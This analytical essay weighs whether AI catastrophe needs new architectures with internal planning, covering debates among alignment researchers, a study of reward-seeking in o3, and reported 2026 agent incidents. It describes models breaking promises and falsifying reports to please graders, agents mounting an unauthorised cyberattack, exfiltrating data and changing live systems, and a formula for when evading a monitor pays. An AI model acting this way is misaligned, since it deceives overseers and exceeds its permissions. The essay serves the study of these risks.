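Ruthenis's most specific worry is about a developer who has good evidence that today's models do not scheme, and so stops thinking about the question and works on making AI more capable. The developer finds a small modification that removes a limitation of the architecture, without noticing that the safety argument depended on that limitation. The new system performs well, so the developer scales it up. The system now has private plans, but nobody has built tools to look for them because everyone believes such plans cannot exist. It hides its intentions until it is powerful enough to act on them.

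In this story, the change comes from ordinary research. AI researchers spend their time looking for limitations to remove, so their work constantly threatens any safety argument that depends on a limitation, even though many of them accept the argument.

One commenter saw a contradiction between the claim that language models are so unlike the feared systems that studying them is nearly useless and the claim that a small modification could turn one into the other. Ruthenis replied that a car engine cannot run anyone over, yet once engineers have a good engine, building the car takes comparatively little work. The commenter answered that developers might only be building soapbox racers. The engine analogy shows that the two claims are consistent, but not that a language model is like the engine.

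A milder version of the story is already possible, because Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning has to pass through text fails if a network uses continuous thoughts. Researchers noticed this change, but they could miss another. A sensible precaution would be to list the architectural properties that each safety argument relies on, so that developers know when they have to redo the argument.

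### One observation, two lessons

Ruthenis debated the importance of search with Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who is much less worried about these scenarios. Pope guessed that a language model works like a vast, fuzzy lookup table. Parts of the input match stored patterns about text, most of them shallow, and each matching pattern adds a prediction to the total. He agreed that the architecture seems badly suited to general-purpose search. But transformers had led the field for more than five years, almost unchanged, despite many attempts to improve on them. Pope took this as evidence that powerful thinking does not need general-purpose search.

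Ruthenis accepted the description but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that if transformers cannot search, they probably cannot reach general intelligence. He also thought that an architecture that could reach it would be different enough to support search, and would bring the dangers of search. He doubted that transformers could simulate researchers accurately enough to speed up work on alignment.

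Pope and Ruthenis both accept that transformers have no general-purpose search, so that fact cannot settle their disagreement over whether transformers can reach general intelligence. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence requires such search and concludes that transformers cannot reach it. Pope rejects that requirement and thinks they can.

Pope's evidence is weaker than it looks, because transformers' long lead shows only that they beat the available alternatives, partly because they are easy to train in parallel. Ruthenis has a harder task, since he must show that search is necessary. He conceded that shallow patterns might include planning heuristics good enough to produce new ideas over many steps, though he expected this to be very inefficient. That concession now looks important, given how much models have since gained from reasoning in writing. Pope was right that transformers could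 go much further, but they did so by doing something more like search than like using a lookup table.

### Can anyone know what an unbuilt AI will be like?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that Ruthenis seemed very sure about the inner workings of systems that do not exist and might never. Ruthenis replied that he was generalising from humans, the only known example of general intelligence. Turner pointed out that one could also generalise from the fact that people tend to care about each other and not to destroy the world.

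Turner's more basic point was that analogies work when the things compared share a mechanism. An engineer can use an electronic circuit to predict how a spring will move because similar equations govern both. Nobody has identified a shared mechanism that would make a future AI scheme as people do. Ruthenis accepted that neither side had worked out how a generally intelligent system operates, but thought the companies trying to build one should have to show that it would be safe. That is a good argument for caution, but it does not support a confident prediction of disaster.

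Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, thought "nearly no data" was an overstatement. Language models mostly follow instructions, he argued, but an AI that useful might have turned out to need drives of its own, as animals do, so that users had to bribe or outwit it. He compared this to people who fear an alien invasion, capture an animal from the aliens' planet and find it easy to train. Ruthenis answered that a tribe could raise a loyal puppy from a nearby city while the city's ruler was planning to wipe the tribe out.

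Kwa thought language models were evidence, by about 1.5 to 1 or 2 to 1, that AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous pursuit of goals. Someone who started at 50% should therefore move to between 60% and 67%. Ruthenis later conceded that his title might have been too strong. He restated his point as a doubt, which few of his critics would reject, about whether the algorithms inside today's forward passes include everything that matters in a general intelligence.

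### A learning algorithm like the brain's

Byrnes is more specific about what comes next. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) together make this argument:

1. The human brain runs a fairly simple learning algorithm, which nobody has worked out and language models do not have.
2. Someone will discover an algorithm of this kind, and it will soon overtake language models while using little computing power.
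3. It will get its abilities from reinforcement learning and planning, not from imitating people.
4. An agent that gets its abilities this way will be ruthless unless its designers know how to prevent that, and at present nobody does.

Therefore, without a breakthrough in alignment, a ruthless superintelligence will probably appear with little warning.

Byrnes's main evidence for the simple algorithm is the cortex, the brain's outer sheet. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and Byrnes believes that it starts out nearly random and learns almost everything. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome. With that one design, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which existed when it evolved. Byrnes argues that language models could never do the same from scratch, however much developers improve them.

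He guesses that training the new kind of AI to human level would take a thousandth of the computing power companies used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, could do this in 23 days at full speed.

Byrnes also expects that once the new method looks relevant to general intelligence at all, taking it to superintelligence will require only 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most about two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which the same step takes millions of person-years. Language models became useful quickly by absorbing what people had written, but he thinks this also limits how far they can go. A system that learns without imitation has to reach human understanding on its own, and nothing in particular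 would stop it there. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, took a lot of work to reach a skilled human's level and very little more to go far beyond it.

### Why would such an agent be ruthless?

Byrnes starts from the fact that random actions almost never achieve anything impressive. If an AI founds a successful company, something must explain how it picked the right actions among so many wrong ones. He sees only two explanations that work in practice. Either the AI copies what skilled people would do, or it searches for actions that would achieve its goals.

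*Foom & Doom 2* uses a made-up example to show how much each stage of training contributes to a language model's abilities. Before training, the model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof. Learning to predict text raises this to 0.1%, training on people's preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. If each doubling of that chance counts as one bit, predicting text supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. Byrnes therefore thinks of language models mainly as imitators, and thinks they are mostly not ruthless because most people aren't. A commenter on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) objected that some bits matter far more than others. A model's goals might take very little information to specify, so a small amount of reinforcement learning could still change them completely.

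The agent Byrnes has in mind would learn from people without imitating them in this way. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn what he wants and what queueing leads to, but it would have no urge to queue unless it already wanted ice cream. Understanding kindness would likewise not make it want to be kind. Its wants would come from a reward function, which is code that scores what happens.

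Code that specifies an agent's rewards is hard to get right. An agent rewarded when people are happy might earn the most reward by drugging them. A penalty for lying can only apply when someone detects the lie, so the agent may learn not to get caught. In one real case, a program playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing.

A further problem comes from planning. The agent cannot ask the reward function about a plan it hasn't carried out, so it uses a learned estimate $V$ of how good each situation is. After moving from situation $s$ to $s'$ and receiving reward $r$, a standard method corrects the estimate as follows:

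$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ how much the future counts. Suppose the estimate is 10, but the reward turns out to be −100 and nothing follows. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the estimate falls to −1, which may be enough to stop the agent from doing the same thing again. If the plan was to rewrite the reward function, though, the correction may never come.

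People also learn from rewards, and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social drives that evolution gave humans, including compassion and a wish to fit in. He thinks the code to give an AI equivalent drives might be only dozens or hundreds of lines long, and he is trying to work out what it should contain. So "ruthless by default" describes what happens if designers do not solve this problem, which Byrnes does not consider unsolvable.

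### Which steps depend on internal search?

Byrnes's argument depends less on internal search than one might expect. His predictions about computing power and research effort concern how efficiently the new algorithm learns. An agent can also learn to exploit a badly written reward without planning, because training strengthens whatever behavior scored well.

Planning matters for the most dangerous behaviour, such as thinking of a new way to seize power and succeeding at the first attempt. Byrnes expects designers to build a planning algorithm into the agent, much as LeCun proposes. Vendrov and Sunshine's doubts about whether gradient descent would discover search therefore don't apply to the agent Byrnes describes. He could be right about the danger even if no transformer ever contains a search procedure.

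Byrnes's argument about ruthlessness is mainly about training rather than architecture, so it can apply to transformers too. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, training on people's preferences removes openly bad behaviour but cannot distinguish sincere kindness from kindness that will end once there is an opportunity. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, which favours the insincere kind. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never reach superintelligence, and some other design will. If developers do find a way to get language models there, it will be by making them pursue results as agents of the other design would. Byrnes expects the other design to come first, but he predicts ruthlessness either way.

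### Would it arrive suddenly?

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepted that a new kind of AI may come but disputed how fast it would advance. The commenter argued that early versions would be inefficient, and that developers would run them on huge clusters and combine them with language models. By the time anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, a larger system would have been automating much of AI research for over a year. The commenter also noted that the field needed many years to develop modern language models, even though a 30-page guide could explain the core of one.

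AlphaZero supports Byrnes's argument less than it first seems to. One commenter estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled to strongly superhuman at Go, a gap of about 5.5 standard deviations among players. For AI in general, the commenter expected ten times the computing power to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top human experts. At that rate, the same gain would take about 38,000 times more computing power.

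Byrnes had anticipated this kind of objection. He argued that a gradual rise needs some bottleneck that lets the new method do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he could not think of one. He added that once developers understood the outline of the algorithm, 100,000 neuroscience papers would help them fill in the details quickly. The commenter proposed efficiency as the bottleneck. The first system to match human experts might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take time. This is at least as plausible as Byrnes's view, which relies on guesses about an algorithm nobody has seen.

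### Could an AI keep its human character?

Many researchers hope that an AI built on human text could learn to pursue ambitious goals without losing its decency, as good scientists and entrepreneurs do. In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one of them proposed periodically repeating character training (teaching a model to follow written principles) while the model learns new things.

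Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years and asked to invent new fields of science. Their weights would have to keep changing, and they would need a standard for choosing which new ideas to keep. He thinks the only standard that would work for so long is whether the ideas achieve some objective, and that over the centuries this objective would gradually replace human text as the main influence on the models.

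He doubted that character training could prevent this. He argued that it works today because, in human writing, a promise to be honest is usually followed by honest behaviour. The further a model drifts from that writing, the weaker the connection becomes. Developers could use an unchanging AI judge instead, but strong training against a fixed judge teaches a model to fool it, and weak training would not keep up with the drift.

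This argument is strongest for an AI that learns alone for centuries, but companies can stop and inspect their systems much sooner. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people who pursue a narrow goal often notice when it conflicts with their deeper values, and that this restrains their learning. An AI that started with decent values might do the same.

Byrnes also claims that language models cannot learn continually as people do. A commenter on his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* disagreed, citing February 2026 work by the company Sakana AI on updating a language model almost instantly from a document. This work only partly answers Byrnes, because absorbing a document someone else wrote is easier than deciding which of one's own new ideas are right.

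### Could today's models make their successors safe?

Byrnes gives two reasons not to count on language models to make the next kind of AI safe, even though models good enough to help invent it could presumably help with safety too. First, he expects them to remain useful tools for researchers, like search engines and programming libraries, and not to discover the new method themselves. Second, even if they do discover it, he sees no reason why safety would get a higher priority when AI does the research than it gets now. Plenty of brilliant people could already be working on how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, but he estimates that perhaps a thousand times more money and effort goes into making them powerful.

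His second answer is persuasive, but it describes a choice that companies and governments could make differently. Cheap AI researchers would also make the imbalance much less expensive to correct.

Byrnes is even less hopeful that the new systems themselves could help with alignment research. He argues that by the time they could, they could already invent superintelligence, which he thinks would be easier. Using weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones is also difficult. If an AI has spent six months building up a company, a supervisor cannot judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it learned. A supervisor that learns this may also pick up the ideas that led the stronger AI astray.

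### What would follow for research and policy?

Ruthenis thinks researchers can learn from experiments on language models how to inspect networks and how gradient descent behaves, but cannot use them to show that a differently built AI would have no private plans. On this view, the most useful research would therefore develop methods for detecting such plans before anyone needs them, and would closely examine changes to architecture.

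Byrnes wants researchers to study reward functions, brains and safe ways of testing agents now, while the method he considers dangerous still looks unimportant. In the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he leaned towards thinking that language models could not wipe out humanity, but he had limited confidence in this and wanted far more people to work on the risk. He still considered brain-like AI a more likely and more neglected threat.

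Ruthenis thought that larger language models were safe and that new theoretical research should be discouraged, so he had little enthusiasm for rules based on scale. He agreed with a commenter who suggested encouraging companies to sell products based on language models, since these products would take the easy profits and leave less reward for inventing something more dangerous. This advice could do harm if language models that reason in text can also be dangerous.

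Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train the new kind of AI once the method is known. Governments might monitor every large data centre and still miss it, so he thinks such monitoring would help only slightly. He also complains that campaigns against language models let researchers who want to replace these models with something more powerful present themselves as allies, often sincerely, by describing their own designs as more controllable or easier to interpret. These researchers mostly run small experiments and publish them online, which he thinks governments have almost no chance of regulating.

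The usefulness of data centre policy depends heavily on how much computing power the new AI would need, which is disputed. If early versions need enormous clusters, as the commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects, governments that already monitor large data centres could have a year or more to act. If Byrnes is right that they would need much less, this monitoring may not detect them. His estimate is a reason to supplement data centre controls, but a poor reason to abandon them, since nobody knows what the algorithm would be.

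## Could current architectures cause a catastrophe without internal search?

Byrnes and Ruthenis expect the worst dangers to come from systems that plan internally. A network that cannot do this might still do great harm if it follows the wrong rules, searches by writing out its reasoning, is used by a malicious person, or fails at the same time as many similar networks.

### A lander that looks for red

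Matthew Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020) describes an agent that only follows rules. It observes the world, decides which of several known situations it is in, and carries out the actions stored for that situation, without comparing plans or scoring outcomes.

The example is a simulated spacecraft that learns to land. A landing pad is any patch of ground between two flags, but every pad in training happens to be red, and the agent learns rules about red ground. If the red patch is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%. If the patch is to the right, it swaps these settings, and if the patch is directly below, it runs both at 35%. When the agent is later used where the pads are blue and one crater is red, it flies skilfully to the crater.

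Better information would not help the lander, because it already has the exact location of the red ground. Hubinger and colleagues described a maze program that fails in much the same way, looking for red things instead of doors. They presented it as a learned optimiser, whereas the lander needs only three rules.

An agent with only three rules can't threaten many people, and Barnett expected that objection. He argued that the same kind of agent could call very powerful subroutines, such as a theorem prover or a program that finds the fastest route to Paris, and that the rules for when to use them could still respond to the wrong feature. One commenter pointed out that finding a route to Paris is search, and asked why humans evolved to search if bundles of heuristics work equally well. Barnett replied that search is only a tool in this example, and that the fault is in the rules that call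 it.

Evan Hubinger thought the agent fitted his framework, as an optimiser whose objective depends on the situation. Barnett compared the agent to a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. The instruction describes this person better than an invented objective that they maximise. The choice of description matters because a tool that looks for a single stored objective could miss a set of nested rules. Hubinger expected such rules to be easy to read. He also thought that abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk still seem to require optimisation, though he was "pretty uncertain" about that.

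Barnett's example supports a weaker claim than the one in its title, because the version that could do serious damage contains search. But it still shows that an architecture without internal search isn't necessarily safe. The search can happen in a program that the network calls or in text that it writes, and the network only has to give that search the wrong goal.

### Learning what the grader wants

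A model that reasons in text can search, but it also needs a goal. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores each attempt. A model can score well by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader will reward. As long as the grader makes no mistakes, both produce the same behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on about 9,200 invented documents each, including memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite, while the other copy read the reverse. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, and the documents never showed an AI acting on anyone's preference. The researchers then compared how often each copy used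 the style:

$$\text{gap} = R_{\text{grader}} - R_{\text{users}},$$

where $R_{\text{grader}}$ is the rate in the copy that believes the grader wants the style, and $R_{\text{users}}$ is the rate in the copy that believes users do. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. (For their main results, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, so that changes near 0% or 100% would not look too small.)

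They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, which required training 36 separate copies of each version. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts between two of the other parties, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

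Another experiment replaced style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

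The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. The experiment also showed that the model nearly always kept its word once it believed that honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

All of this comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that the public used. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result could mean either that a model does not seek reward or that the documents had not changed its beliefs enough. Their method did pick out two models that Redwood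 Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

Alexander Meinke, who supervised the study, distinguishes this tendency from ordinary cheating in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). A well-known program that learned to win points by spinning a boat in circles cheated without any concept of a grader. A model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice is behaving well, but its reason for doing so disappears when nobody is checking. Meinke thinks models now become reward-seekers fairly consistently, though the Olmo result is a reason to doubt that all of them do.

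### Why varied training might make this worse

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with computation held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, even a very rare habit of reasoning about reward can take over if the training is varied enough.

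To see roughly why, suppose training reinforces 1,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets reinforced about 100 times, or twice if there are 500 kinds. Asking what the grader wants works on every kind, so training can reinforce it 1,000 times in either case. Hubinger and colleagues' argument for search had the same structure, with many situations favouring one general procedure over many special ones.

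But doing the task as intended also works everywhere. Variety in training would therefore favour some general strategy over a collection of tricks, but that strategy might be the wrong one because the grader makes mistakes.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses what happens when the grader's mistakes include missing broken rules. In a simple version, an agent earns a reward $r$ for completing its mission. Breaking a safety rule raises its chance of success from $p$ to $q$, and a monitor detects the violation with probability $d$ and imposes a penalty $c$. Breaking the rule pays on average if

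$$(q - p)\,r > d\,c.$$

If the reward is 1, the penalty is 2, and breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 30% to 90%, then breaking it increases the agent's expected reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than 30% of violations. More training can teach the agent to evade the monitor, which lowers the detection rate $d$, so a system can become less safe as it trains. Baum adds that an agent able to recognise alignment training might learn to respect the rules only during that training.

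None of this needs a new architecture or a search procedure inside a forward pass. Ajeya Cotra named no new architecture either in her prediction in the *Appendices* to *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). She expects an eventual AI takeover if developers keep training more powerful agents on diverse tasks with human feedback and automated rewards, even if they test for bad behaviour and train against it. The o3 results fit the early part of that prediction, in which models learn to pursue the score, but provide no evidence about the takeover.

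### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Meinke thinks reward-seeking explains the attack. He argues that training had surely never rewarded hacking into Hugging Face, so the agents must have worked out that it would help them score well. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, suggested that automated graders had rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which made more cheating likely. The two explanations are compatible, and both concern training rather than the design of the network.

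OpenAI then began to publish its cases. It released six reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that these reports described models that hid mistakes and made up data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that there were 19 cases by mid-October. In the more serious ones, agents took data without permission, spent money that was not theirs or changed live systems. Most cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

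In at least two of the cases, the agent's written reasoning questioned whether the action was ethical or permitted, and the agent then went ahead. At least part of the reasoning that led to the violation was therefore readable, which helps monitoring. But these cases also show that reasoning in text was enough for these agents to find a goal, meet an obstacle and persuade themselves to proceed anyway.

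Other developers' agents probably behave in similar ways. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Lists like this can't show how common such behaviour is, because they leave out ordinary runs and incidents nobody noticed. Commenting on OpenAI's reports in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls getting around restrictions to finish a task an early form of instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same steps useful, such as getting around obstacles.

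### When a person supplies the goal

People can use a model to cause harm even if it has no aims of its own. Ruthenis thought larger language models would not cause human extinction by accident, but he made an exception for misuse. The damage a malicious user could do depends on the models' capabilities, and an attack on a signature scheme gives some indication of those capabilities.

A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that substantially weakens HAWK. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* describes the attack as halving the strength of HAWK's keys. Key strength is an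 exponent, so if breaking a key used to take $2^{128}$ steps, it would now take $2^{64}$, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage fees, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). The model worked in a multi-agent setting, and people mainly managed the project and checked computations. They did not need to contribute much expertise in cryptography, but they did have to push the model to attempt hard problems. In some of the prompts, which Willison (2026) reprinted, the researchers complained that the models assume the problem is impossible and don't try. The researchers kept insisting on new attacks worth publishing.

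In this case, the model supplied the rare skill, and people supplied the goal and the persistence. That is worrying for misuse, because a malicious user would already have both. Nobody has shown whether Mythos Preview searches within its forward passes, but the answer would make little difference to the victim of an attack.

No production system used HAWK, so the attack harmed nobody, and publishing it helped defenders. Breaking a scheme on paper is also far from causing a catastrophe, which might require materials, laboratory work or access to many well-defended systems at once. The result shows that a current model can do original expert work in a field where errors are easy to check. It is weaker evidence about tasks where a mistake sets the work back by months and nobody can check the answer quickly.

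### Many systems and no schemer

A commenter on Barnett's essay gave the example of an ant colony, which searches for food through the behaviour of many ants, each following simple rules. Occasionally a trail closes into a loop, and the ants march in a circle until they die. No ant intends this, and the outcome is hard to predict from the rules.

AI systems could fail together more easily than ants, because many of them are copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 copies run important services, and each has a 1% chance of failing badly on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail a day, and the chance that 30 or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If the copies all share one wrong rule, like a fleet of landers that look for red, there could instead be a 1% chance each day that all 1,000 fail at once. The average number of failures is the same,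 but society can prepare for ten failures a day much more easily than for a thousand at once.

Systems that supervise each other can also fail together. In one case Forlini describes, an agent got around a restriction, and the model grading its work marked some of the resulting answers correct. In another, a model acting as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. These two failures were separate, but a company that relied on AI at every level could suffer several such failures at once without its systems conspiring.

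Competition could cause a catastrophe more slowly. People have wiped out many species unintentionally by changing their habitats. If companies and governments hand more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster, conditions might gradually become unsuitable for people, even if every system does roughly what its owner asked. Systems without private plans would not resist being switched off, but that helps only if people notice the problem in time and can still manage without them. This route has the least direct evidence of the three, since nobody has measured how close any essential service is to the point where people could no longer run it without AI.

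### The case that these harms are limited

Researchers who expect catastrophe only from new architectures can accept nearly all of this. The incidents did limited damage, and in the cases Forlini describes in most detail, the agents were trying to finish an assigned task. Afterwards, OpenAI strengthened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. An AI that set out to disempower humanity would have to keep making new plans as people noticed it and tried to stop it, and nobody has shown an AI doing that.

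*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* is far more pessimistic but focuses on the same ability. It argues that an AI capable of science on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have to overcome many novel and diverse obstacles, and would probably pursue unwanted goals. Stored responses are least useful against obstacles that nobody has met before, so Hubinger's doubt about agents without optimisation is most convincing here.

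The reply is a good reason not to treat the incidents as small catastrophes, but it does not show that the missing ability has to come from a new architecture. An agent carrying out a plan over months has plenty of time to write things down, and the work on HAWK continued for 60 hours on a problem that experts had not solved. The fact that people corrected the agents' behaviour is also not very reassuring, because they often took months to find it.

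### What would separate an accident from a catastrophe?

The most informative experiment would test how an agent responds to resistance. Researchers could give an agent a goal that takes weeks, in a sealed copy of a company's network, and have a team block each approach it tries. An agent that gives up or repeats itself could still cause a serious accident, but people could contain it. One that keeps finding new approaches, especially ones unlike anything in its training, would have much of the ability that the view's defenders say current architectures lack.

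Researchers could address the question about architecture by running the same test with the agent's written reasoning cut short. If the agent lost the ability, that would mean the ability depended on the text, and monitors that read the text would have a chance to catch a dangerous plan. If the agent kept the ability, the network would be planning internally to a degree no experiment has yet found.

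It also matters whether a goal outlasts the task. A model that pursues a high score for its own sake may have no further aim once it has the score. Højmark and colleagues note that a model could instead seek approval to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding retraining, and their method cannot distinguish between these motives. The same unexplained aim appearing in separate runs with different graders would be a much worse sign than any single violation.

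A useful test of misuse risk would compare people with and without a model's help on tasks as long and difficult as a real attack. If beginners using the model performed nearly as well as experts, the risk would hardly depend on the model's own goals. To study failures across many systems, researchers could measure how often copies of a model make the same mistake on the same day. Operators could also practise running essential services with the AI switched off.

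None of these tests can safely give an AI a real catastrophic option, so even an excellent test record has to be extrapolated to the case that matters most. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because an AI has to reject a catastrophic option the first time it really has one.

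## How much confidence do these claims deserve?

Researchers who expect the danger to come from future architectures differ widely in how sure they sound, and some have changed their tone over the years. Several also predicted that language models would never do certain things, and the events of 2026 partly test those predictions.

### "Totally safe"

Thane Ruthenis wrote in 2023 that language models of any size should be "totally safe" in terms of human extinction risk. Several critics, including Alex Turner, objected to his certainty more than to his reasoning, and one commenter called the essay overconfident in several places. Ruthenis replied that Turner relied just as heavily on an unproven model of intelligence.

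That is a fair reply to anyone who is sure AI will be safe, but Turner put the chance of a huge catastrophe on the current course at 5% to 15%. Turner expected the danger to come from software that turns models into agents, not from schemes hidden within a forward pass.

Ruthenis later wrote in *A Bear Case* (March 2025) that no known way of improving AI would lead to general intelligence, but that he was "not fully committed to this model yet". That September, in a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he was surer than ever, yet he still gave about a 20% chance that language models would become a transformative technology, set off runaway technological change or wipe out humanity. That figure is hard to reconcile with "totally safe", although it includes good outcomes, so his estimate for extinction alone may be much lower.

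### "Not soon, not ever"

Steven Byrnes moved the other way. In 2020, when a commenter described Byrnes as emphatic that transformers could not scale to general intelligence, he replied that he did not feel emphatic. He was unsure whether his model of intelligence was right and whether he was applying it to transformers correctly. He also would not have been shocked if someone had filled the gaps by adding memory, tree search or more recurrence.

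In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) wrote that he expected language models to level off before they could transform the world. Two years later, he wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that they would not reach superintelligence whatever developers added to them, "not soon, not ever", but added that he could be wrong and that others should plan for that possibility. He did not argue for the claim there, and has since said that he has never published a full case for it and does not intend to, although scattered posts cover parts of it. Because readers cannot check the reasoning behind this claim, his most confident, it should count for less than the arguments he has set out in detail.

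In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to the 2023 post, standing by most of it but regretting the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines get much better with every version and are not going to take over the world, and that language models might likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. This version of the forecast is clearer but harder to test, because he can class any new ability as one of the things that matter less. His one definite test is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. A single success by a language model would be strong evidence against him, but no number of failures could prove "not ever".

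Other sceptics did predict an ordinary plateau. *My AI Predictions for 2027* expected one, arguing that human thinking comes in two kinds and language models are good at only one. Progress in 2026 makes that forecast look wrong.

Beren Millidge claimed the least, and his forecast has held up best. In a tentative postscript on learned optimisers in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which he has apparently not revised, he noted that an optimiser could form across several forward passes if earlier passes could leave information for later ones. He added that giving a model a scratch-pad was almost entirely meant to allow this. Reasoning models now work in much this way.

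### The mathematics of 2026

Ruthenis also predicted in 2023 that language models would make no "stellar scientific discoveries". Mathematics has put this to the hardest test so far.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely a standard formula can estimate the number of primes. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had made progress on a related problem in the process. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Claude had raised a lower bound in that problem from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude searched in text on a very large scale. It wrote about 31 million tokens, mostly while looking for a workable approach, and all 650 ideas from its first round failed.

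Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

Three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, had a proof. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that it is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs, and it passed. Nobody has a version that people can read, though Alpöge tried to produce one. Romero reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that this attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge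 called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Other major results came within a few months. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and, like the Riemann hypothesis, carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) that in October the company posted papers by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs show that computing the permanent of a matrix takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, a question that had been open since the late 1970s.

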